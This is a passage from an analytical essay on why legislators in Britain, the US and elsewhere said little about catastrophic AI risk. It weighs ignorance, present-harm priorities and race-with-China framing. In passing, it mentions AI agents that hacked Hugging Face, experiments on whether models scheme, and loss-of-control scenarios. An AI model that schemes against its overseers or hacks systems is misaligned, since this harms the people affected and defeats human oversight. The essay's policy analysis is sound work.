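With the figures above, the formula correctly returns 388, but it is extremely sensitive to *f*. If the researcher assumes a false-positive rate of 2 per cent and the real rate is 1 per cent, the model will flag 559 speeches and the corrected estimate will be 184. If the real rate is 3 per cent, the estimate will be 593. Five errors in 375 speeches are compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 3 per cent, so a validation test of that size can't distinguish these cases.

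False flags increase with the total amount of talk about AI, which would also distort comparisons. A parliament that discussed AI constantly would look more worried than one that rarely did, even if both had heard the same number of warnings. For the same reason, an apparent rise in warnings over time could reflect only an increase in talk about AI.

The remedy is for people to read the flagged speeches. Two coders could read 750 in a few weeks, and they would miss only the 19 or so real cases that the model did not flag. Until someone does this, any machine-generated figure for how often parliaments discuss loss of control should carry a prominent warning.

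How researchers select speeches also matters. Ajda Pretnar Žagar's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, from the University of Helsinki, covers 1,025 British parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI between 2015 and July 2022, but uses only the sentences that contained the term. A program sorted these sentences into four groups, which turned out to concern healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. A group about the risks of AI first appeared when Pretnar Žagar added material from December 2022 to April 2024. The timing fits the Bletchley Park summit, and she calls the shift encouraging.

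Some of that shift may come from how the speeches were selected, though. The earlier material included any speech that mentioned AI, even in passing, while the later material consisted of 501 speeches from debates with AI in the title. Speakers in a debate about AI are much more likely to discuss its risks than someone who mentions AI once in a speech on hospitals. The group also doesn't distinguish catastrophic risks from others, so it is only weak evidence that British legislators had begun to discuss loss of control by early 2024.

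### Surveys of what members of Congress say anywhere

Another way to check for hidden concern is to look at everything a politician has said in public, not just speeches. An amateur researcher tried this for all of Congress, for a few hundred dollars, and posted the results online in January 2026. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the member from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), how worried they were about a danger to humanity as a whole, and how much they focused on competition with China.

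Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members appeared to take very advanced AI seriously, and about a third of those seemed to care mainly about beating China. That leaves roughly 14 members, under 3 per cent of Congress, who took very advanced AI seriously and had at least some concern about its safety.

These figures are rough. The researcher checked the quotes in the published summary and found few errors, but described the scores as noisy. That is normal when one language model grades material gathered by another. At least one member made the list based on very few statements. The 151 blanks are also ambiguous, because a web search will find a senator who gives weekly interviews more easily than a new House member whose views appear only in a local paper.

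Anusha Mathur, a journalist who did similar work by hand for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, ended up with even more blanks. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members, fewer than half of Congress, and sorted them by whether they were positive or critical about AI in general. The results therefore don't directly measure views on catastrophic risk, but they do show how easily such labels can change. Mathur emailed every member to check the classification, and anxious press officers began to call. The final version counted a dozen fewer Democrats as critical than the first.

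Even so, the amateur survey is useful evidence against the explanation that members worried about extinction but never got time on the floor to say so. It covered a much wider range of sources than any study of transcripts, including podcasts, interviews and press statements, and still found only about 20 people.

In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a bipartisan "road map" for AI legislation after spending months arranging briefings with executives, campaigners and experts. The road map and the material that came with it also referred to existential risks only once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). That reference was to a briefing at which some participants were "quite concerned about the possibilities for AI systems to cause severe harm" and others were more optimistic. So someone had raised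 the subject with senators in person, even though the documents barely mentioned it.

### The case that the counts look in the wrong place

The largest study of parliamentary speech, by Chueri and Törnberg, leaves out many of the places where catastrophic risk was most likely to come up. It covered only lower or single houses, so it excluded the House of Lords. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence within three weeks in January 2026, including one, according to Parallel Parliament, on an international moratorium. It isn't clear whether the study's British data include Westminster Hall, where MPs debated AI safety in December 2025.

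They also excluded the US Senate. This is a serious gap here because Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders are all senators. Senators make up less than a fifth of Congress but about a third of the members the amateur survey listed as taking very advanced AI seriously.

Plenary counts also miss a lot of testimony in committees. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses testified on the general governance of AI, the subject area where loss of control would most naturally fall, and 53 of them appeared before the Senate. None of the report's twelve subject areas is catastrophic risk, so its figures don't show how much of the testimony was relevant. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from six Senate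 hearings in 2023 and 2024, but it groups passages by theme and doesn't count them.

There are clear signs that the subject did come up in settings that a search of floor debates would miss. According to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, the Canadian Parliament held hearings on superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, takes some credit for those hearings. In April 2026, a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI "took a turn toward the existential", in the words of a news story that appears as Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

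Much of what committees add, however, comes from witnesses. In one transcript from the UK Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that large language models could not yet carry out long-term plans, an ability that a machine would seem to need "to overcome human resistance". This plainly refers to loss of control, but a count of legislators' own statements should leave it out.

Legislators can also express concern without making a speech. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by 5 May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed a ControlAI statement that cites the risk of extinction and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. That would be around 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons.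 Some of them may never have mentioned the risk in the chamber, and Hansard does not record signatures on a campaign group's website.

The figure needs some care because lgonza and the post's co-author disclose that they belong to an organisation that works with ControlAI. More importantly, ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began approaching British politicians in December 2024. The signatures it collected are therefore good evidence of concern in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence that large numbers of MPs had been quietly worried since 2023. They may even be evidence against this, if many signatories began to take the idea seriously only after a briefing.

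When the data end matters at least as much as which chambers they cover. Chueri and Törnberg stopped collecting in April 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and before the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes. Sanders' promise of a similar bill in the US Senate also came later. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported that promise and still called Sanders one of the few members of Congress to warn consistently about AI. The study's totals therefore don't show how legislatures talk about AI at the end of 2026, though the earlier cutoff is not an error.

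### A test from Swedish newspapers

If the rules of the chamber kept worried politicians from talking about catastrophic risk, they could still have written about it in newspapers, where party groups don't allocate speaking time. Sweden offers a small test of this. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, researchers searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish papers from 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI, read them all, and kept the 74 that were really about it.

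Three coders (an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist) divided the articles among themselves. They recorded whether each article's central argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk. Passing mentions didn't count. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people in industry wrote the remaining 4 together.

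Academics wrote eight of the eleven articles about long-term risk, and people with industry ties, some working with academics, wrote the other three. Politicians wrote none. In the study's breakdown by risk, nine of the politicians' articles raise no risk and three raise a short-term one, though this total of 12 doesn't quite match the count elsewhere in the study's tables.

The numbers are small. If the eleven long-term articles had been spread at random among the 74, there would still have been about an 8 per cent chance that none of them fell among the politicians' 14. The study also didn't measure how often two coders would agree about the same article. Academics led the debate on AI in general, but their warnings about extinction came from rather few people. All four of the long-term articles with a mathematician among their authors involved the same mathematician, and none of the eleven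 had an author in computer science.

The Swedish study partly supports the idea that the counts are drawn from the wrong source, because the parliamentary record alone would not have revealed the public argument about extinction that was already under way in 2023. But politicians weren't taking part in that argument. They had been quiet about long-term risk in the Riksdag, and parliamentary rules can't explain why they were also quiet about it in the newspapers.

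### How much of the silence this explains

The counts probably don't miss much for 2023 and 2024. In the Swedish opinion pages and Schumer's road map, which are both outside the plenary record, politicians also said little or nothing about catastrophic risk. A complete search of committees and upper houses would certainly add speeches from those years, particularly in Washington, but it would have to add a great many to make the subject look common.

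The argument is much stronger for 2025 to April 2026, at least for Britain, the United States and Canada. Members in all three countries raised the subject in venues that the largest study doesn't cover, and a reader who relied on lower-house debates would get the timing wrong, perhaps by a year or more. The amateur survey still found few worried members of Congress in January 2026, so the counts seem to miss an active minority rather than a majority.

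It is hard to say what the counts miss elsewhere. Ten of the 33 parliaments, including those of Sweden, New Zealand and Taiwan, have only one chamber, so no upper house debates were left out. But their committee records and written questions could still contain warnings that the plenary debates lack.

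## Are legislators uninformed, or do they rightly put present harms first?

Most national legislators said little about catastrophic AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and observers disagree about why. Campaigners who brief politicians usually say that legislators had neither the time nor the knowledge to raise it. Critics of the extinction warnings say that legislators were right to leave it alone and focus on people AI was already harming. If the campaigners are right, a good briefing should change what a legislator says in debate, whereas the critics' view implies that a well-informed legislator should go on talking about deepfakes and biased hiring.

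### Busy people with small offices

The most detailed evidence of ignorance comes from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, one of its policy advisers, García Martínez, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. They were split roughly equally between MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant that they had used a chatbot for simple jobs such as help with a speech. The estimate is an impression from conversations, not the result of a test.

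Small offices are a large part of the problem. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. Hardly any office can spare someone to read about AI for a week. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. The firms also have far more access to ministers than campaigners do.

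Some of their objections suggest unfamiliarity too. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian said that if a company built something unacceptably dangerous, its board would step in. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. But not every objection should be put down to ignorance. Some suspected the heads of AI companies of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, as do many academics who know the subject well.

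An AI safety advocate who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington in May and June 2023 came away with a similar impression, that Congress had no settled opinions about AI policy yet and many staff seemed keen to learn. Many asked whether the advocate had draft legislation. The advocate thought the meetings had mostly moved the subject up offices' lists of AI priorities, but admitted that staff had many other things to deal with. Someone else with experience of AI policy in Washington replied that many offices hire staff for their skill at pretending to listen.

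The advocate also chose not to stress loss of control or superintelligence, listing them among other dangers. That may have been good tactics in 2023, but a staff member could sit through a meeting about AI risk without learning that serious people feared losing control of the technology altogether. Campaigners' caution therefore probably explains some of the ignorance.

There are few independent measurements of what legislators know about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. Its authors knew of only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI, and that study also covered local officials. The best estimates of what national legislators know therefore come from people trying to persuade them.

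### What a signature is worth

About one in three of the lawmakers whom García Martínez's team met later signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. People had warned the team at the start that no lawmaker would sign such a strongly worded statement. About a year later, lgonza and a co-author reported a conversion rate of about 48.5 per cent from more than 160 meetings held by 5 May 2026.

The newer figure excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before the meeting and those who signed by email. The rise from a third to nearly half may therefore reflect a better pitch, more alarming news about AI or a different way of counting.

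The figures also imply that many signatories didn't need a meeting. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a different unconvinced politician, a rate of 48.5 per cent would give only about 78 of the 125 signatures, leaving more than a third unexplained by meetings. ControlAI's British supporters sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with five to ten signatures. Perhaps some signatories were already worried, and others followed colleagues.

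The statement is milder than a warning of extinction. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not a signatory agrees with them. It says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services. Signatories then assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the UK to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". García Martínez treats a signature as acknowledging the concern about extinction, which seems fair, but signatories do not have to say that extinction is likely. An MP from the governing party could sign mainly to remind ministers of a promise.

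There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. People who accept a meeting with an unfamiliar campaign group are probably more curious than those who ignore the email, and García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. The briefings also relied heavily on authority. García Martínez advises against opening with just the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, and suggests showing the parliamentarian the list of famous people who have said so. A signature won this way may reflect trust in Geoffrey Hinton more than any new understanding of AI. Everyone who has published these figures also has ties to the campaign. However, the team does count signatures rather than compliments, because García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time.

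Even so, if these politicians had already weighed the warnings and set them aside, a 45-minute meeting with a stranger should not have persuaded so many of them to sign. For the third to a half who signed, lack of knowledge or lack of an occasion to speak up seems to be the better explanation of their earlier silence. It is less clear why the other half to two-thirds heard the same briefing and did not sign. Some may have disliked signing anything, but others may have understood the argument and thought it wrong or unimportant.

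### The argument that extinction talk distracts

The main argument for putting present harms first is that time a committee spends on superintelligence is time it does not spend on software that is wrongly refusing people jobs or loans. The journal *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a critical reply. The editors wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." They wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them.

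Many who hold this view also distrust the people who warn of catastrophic risk. An opinion article in the science magazine Undark asks why those who build and profit from AI are leading these warnings, and suggests that warning of a hypothetical danger is much easier for them than dealing with harms they are causing now. Other critics worry about who gets heard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can leave documented social, economic and environmental harms out of view.

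*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step. The argument starts from the claims that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. According to the argument, if all this happens, the talk distracts from the harm AI does today.

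Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the causal claims. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models but signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one risk always takes attention from another, though they concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a rule about removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues aren't neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but readers can check each step of their argument.

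The reply about attention is weaker for parliaments than for the public, because debating time is limited and a slot used for superintelligence can't be used for another subject. But loss of control took up so little of the record before 2025 that it can't have pushed much else out. The distraction argument may still help to explain the silence, since legislators who believe it have a good reason to avoid the subject.

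Swoboda and colleagues discuss two more arguments that could lead a thoughtful legislator to the same conclusion. The first is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through familiar human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor oversight, so laws against those failings will also prevent the catastrophe. They reply that someone has to study the catastrophic scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

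The second argument is that people will have many chances to prevent a catastrophe. They can decline to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons or turn it off. The parliamentarian who trusted company boards made a version of this argument. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances offer little protection, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. The earlier chances are more promising, but they require someone to act, and legislators are among the few people who can.

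### Are the warnings too speculative?

Other critics object to the extinction argument itself. In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) judge it by three standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it is right by the norms of the speaker's society. They conclude that the argument falls short on all three, and fear that it will draw attention and money away from existing problems.

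Their objection on truth is the most philosophical. They think people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence assume that intelligence comes just from arranging matter in the right way. They reject this assumption, borrowing an analogy from the philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett that a poem consists of stanzas, not ink. On this view, a mind is not something an engineer can assemble.

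That may be right about minds, but it has less to do with loss of control than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control, and none requires the system to be conscious, or to be intelligent in a philosopher's sense. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so whether or not they count as intelligent. The question of sincerity is more useful to a legislator, who has to decide whom to trust, but a company head who warns for selfish reasons can still be correct.

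Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable number of the papers defined uncontrollable AI by inner states such as consciousness, and few said much about infrastructure, corporate power or politics. A legislator who had read them would have had some reason to find them unconvincing.

However, Bareis and colleagues excluded work without peer review, which they say dominates this debate. They also searched for papers in September 2024, before Apollo Research's December 2024 experiments on whether AI models scheme. García Martínez recommends showing those experiments to parliamentarians.

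Bareis and colleagues also argue that extinction warnings are already shaping policy. They cite the California bill and a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, repeated the warning. Neither example involves a national legislator. Newsom also vetoed the bill, and Swoboda and colleagues cite it to make the opposite point.

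Surveys of experts give the critics limited support. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to a two-round survey in spring 2024, and 22 answered the first round. These 22 could choose up to three AI risks that stood out as threats to democratic societies. Twelve (55 per cent) chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation, nine chose discrimination, and only five (23 per cent) chose the safety and security of advanced AI.

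A question about democracy will naturally bring disinformation to mind, so the wording matters. When Ojanen and colleagues asked the same people to rank seven emerging issues in AI governance, misalignment and the safety of advanced models came fourth, with an average rank of 3.76. The top issue, the chips, energy and data centres that AI needs, averaged 3.38. That gap means very little because so few people answered.

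A larger and more recent panel did not put present harms clearly first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, 12.5 per cent of them would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 and disinformation at 22.1. AI with dangerous capabilities tied for fourth place at 21.6 per cent, while misalignment was not in the top five. A legislator who followed this panel would often talk about AI-assisted weapons, and perhaps less about systems that escape control.

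### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 from Britain. They assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how serious they would be.

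The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument held for individuals, the same headlines should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms:

| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
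| First (3,000 people) | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second (3,000) | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | How serious would they be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third (4,800) | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Can AI cause them? | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | How serious would they be? | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

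The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. Only one of the seven changes is negative. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the change disappeared when they repeated the question in the larger third experiment. In every condition, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

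This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they heard about last. It is much weaker evidence about parliaments, because the participants only gave ratings and never had to choose between two subjects for a three-minute speech. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to an institution's agenda, funding and regulatory attention.

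### Legislators who had heard the evidence

The critics' best example is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose members had time to learn about the subject. For *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), they heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and had an Oxford professor of computer science as their adviser. They concluded that fears of existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities", and that the government had moved too far towards a narrow idea of AI safety. Their chair, Baroness Stowell, said that some of the exaggerated predictions came from technology firms, according to Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs*.

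Ignorance can't explain that conclusion, or the one another Lords committee had already published in 2018. Its members discussed superintelligent machines for their report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

But the 2024 committee did take catastrophic risk seriously. Its members distinguished existential risk, a threat to human life globally, from catastrophic risk, which they defined as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage. They thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but possible, and were troubled that the government had no agreed warning signs for one. They called for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, and said it would be naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. These peers went further on catastrophic risk than most national legislators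 did at the time, so it would be wrong to cite them to justify other legislators' silence about it.

The inquiry's scope also influenced its conclusion. Members had set out to examine large language models over the next three years, and a danger that most experts expected later was bound to look less urgent on that timescale. They noted that AI systems able to carry out sophisticated hacks online, largely on their own, did not seem to exist yet, though they allowed for sudden advances. The Hugging Face incident happened about two and a half years later, within the period the inquiry covered. It was not a catastrophe, but a committee taking evidence now would probably write that chapter differently.

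Even peers who had read the same report disagreed about it. In the Lords debate on 21 November 2024, committee member Kamall (2024) described catastrophic risks as unlikely in the next few years but not impossible (*Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, objected that the committee had given existential risk only seven of its report's 259 paragraphs (Parallel Parliament transcript). He compared taking precautions to buying fire insurance, which people do without expecting a fire.

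The insurance comparison points to a real gap in the committee's reasoning, because a low probability alone does not settle how much time a risk deserves. Members accepted that there was a "remote chance" of an existential disaster and, on that basis, advised that it should not take attention from smaller risks. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, is 1 in 10,000 over a decade. The expected loss is then about 6,900 lives, several times the committee's threshold for a catastrophe.

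But nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is far too high or far too low, and a large enough imagined disaster will justify attention at almost any odds. Omaar gave senators a good example in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* in late 2023. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and Omaar argues that halting the research would have been a mistake. Omaar, who works for a technology think tank, considers talk of "God-like AI" misleading but advised against ignoring the subject, because some experts warn of the danger, others dismiss it, and policymakers can't tell which group is right. Omaar suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, to watch for signs of human-level AI.

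A better argument for putting present harms first is that legislators know what to do about them. A law against deepfake pornography can help people within a year or two, whereas an MP worried about loss of control may have no obvious bill to propose. This was a serious obstacle in 2023, when Washington staff kept asking for draft legislation. Campaigners and legislators have since drafted texts, so it is now a weaker excuse.

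### What a fair test would look like

The examples of the Lords committee and ControlAI's signatories don't show how information affects legislators in general. The peers had chosen to spend months on AI, and the politicians in ControlAI's figures had mostly chosen to accept a briefing from one side of the argument. Signing is also different from raising the subject in Parliament. Some signatories later obtained debates or proposed an amendment, but nobody seems to have published how often signatories raised the subject there before and after signing, compared with similar members who didn't sign.

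Researchers have come closer to a proper test with other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, before and after they heard about the danger. The design resembles ControlAI's briefings and has the same weakness, since people who attend such a talk are not typical and there was no comparison group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study in which a researcher gave AI experts randomly assigned readings about the risk. Random assignment matters because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what they read.

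A test on MPs could work in the same way. Researchers would group all MPs who are not ministers by party and by whether they had ever spoken about AI. They would randomly offer half of each group a briefing on loss of control that gave the best arguments on both sides, and the other half an equally long briefing on deepfakes and biased software. Over the next year, coders who did not know which briefing each MP had been offered would record every mention of loss of control and of present harms in the MPs' speeches, committee questions and written questions. The comparison would have to include MPs who turned the offer down, since those who accept are likely to differ from those who don't.

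If ignorance was the main cause of the silence, legislators in the first half should raise loss of control more often. If they can explain the risk in a later questionnaire but still don't raise it, the critics would have a much stronger case that informed legislators put other things first. If they raise it more but speak less about deepfakes, there would at last be some evidence of distraction inside a parliament.

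The Commons is rather small for this test. Suppose 550 MPs take part, 5 per cent would raise loss of control in a normal year, 40 per cent of those offered the briefing accept, and attending lifts the share who speak from 5 to 12 per cent. About 21 MPs in the half offered the briefing would raise the subject, against about 14 in the other half, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect only if the briefing lifted the share among those who attend to roughly 21 per cent. A test across several parliaments could detect smaller effects. MPs also talk to each other, which would make the comparison less clear, and García Martínez would have to stop asking for introductions to colleagues while the test ran.

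ControlAI already does much of what such a test needs. Its advisers write to politicians they have never met and can see only two or three a week, so most politicians have to wait. If the advisers chose at random whom to approach first, anyone could compare what the early group said in Parliament with what those still waiting said.

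## The case that national competition and sovereignty crowd the risk out

Legislators could have understood catastrophic AI risk well before 2025 and still kept quiet about it, because a briefing on loss of control doesn't make the subject comfortable to raise. If colleagues see AI as a race against China, or as an industry their country needs to own, a member who calls the technology dangerous may seem to be arguing that their country should fall behind.

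This worry is older than ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, cites 2018 work by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and argues that a race for the best AI, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely.

### How a warning comes to sound like surrender

The argument starts from the idea that only one country can lead in AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was describing AI as a race with China as early as 2016, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he opens the 8 May 2025 hearing by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that the winner will shape the century's global order.

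If the prize is that large, the main danger is delay. Cruz warned against letting any regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", hold back the development or use of AI. His warning covered government guidance documents too. He also complained that Joe Biden's executive order on AI had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque, laying the groundwork for audits". On this view, calling AI dangerous makes losing the competition more likely, whether or not the description is true.

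Legislators then answer warnings about the technology with arguments about rival countries. In the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer acknowledged that some members had raised existential risk. He replied that it was naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI, and added, "We cannot afford to be left behind" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*). His argument that other countries would go ahead anyway is harder to answer than a denial of the danger would have been.

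Ministers responsible for growth have another reason to sound calm. They want firms to invest in AI and the public to use it, and both are easier if the government seems to have the dangers under control. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told an audience at his party's conference that the country had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said it lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer Breese quotes thought Narayan was overstating the law. Even if he was right, a national ban would not protect the country from a superintelligence built in California.

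The race also changes what people mean by words like "risk". After the May 2025 hearing, Cruz said that losing to China would have "catastrophic" consequences (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). In June 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026)). A researcher who searched transcripts for such words to find debate about catastrophic AI risk would have to exclude these remarks.

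Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, sums up the position in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri thinks it assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that racing makes a country safer, and rejects all three claims. Against the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure is less decisive than it looks, because a senator could see a small lead as easy to lose and therefore as a reason to hurry.

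China's own rules are a better objection, because they show that a country can regulate AI and still compete. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help its industry, but it kept security assessments and compulsory filings about algorithms. Those rules are largely about controlling content, so they are not a model for preventing loss of control.

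### Where the race language comes from

In the early debates, industry speakers consistently used the metaphor of a race, while legislators more often used metaphors of war, journeys or machines. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, found this by sorting the metaphors in 300,000 words of talk about AI from the EU, Britain and the United States, much of it from committee meetings.

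Stone argues that the race metaphor hides the important choice of whether to race at all. If everyone accepts that the prize is worth having and that the race has begun, rules exist only to stop cheating. Campaigners may have accidentally reinforced this way of thinking. Stone thinks that when they describe AI in the language of war without naming an enemy, the public assumes the enemy is a foreign state and wants a national champion to beat it. Stone's evidence about the public comes from social media comments, so this is only a plausible guess.

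At the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, company witnesses presented AI as unstoppable and as an expression of American values, and several senators spoke the same way. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach argues that senators picked up these ideas from the witnesses. But some senators seem to have arrived with them. Leach pairs a remark by an executive at the chip maker Nvidia that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a very similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker made his at the first hearing and the executive spoke at the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

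Leach's hearings also show that competition with China wasn't the only reason to dismiss a slowdown. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired them, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. He was describing a scramble for money, which companies would have joined even if China had no AI industry.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also said, in testimony that Abiri quotes, that pausing would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values". A senator who believed both claims would have had good reason to worry about AI and still oppose slowing it down.

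Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, changed his emphasis more clearly. In 2023 he suggested to senators that an agency should license powerful AI systems, according to a comment quoted in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*. At Cruz's hearing two years later, he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*). The president and the committee had also changed by then, so it is hard to know how much of the shift was about China.

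Some people in government sincerely feared that China would win the AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a journalist's account of Biden administration officials who had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to keep China from winning. It also quotes a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the US–China race for dominance a story that began as fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who profit from it. Abiri partly disagrees and finds similar rhetoric in Beijing, where Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Whether legislators believed in the race matters more for explaining their silence than who is right about it, and many American legislators clearly did believe in it.

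### Growing faster and depending less

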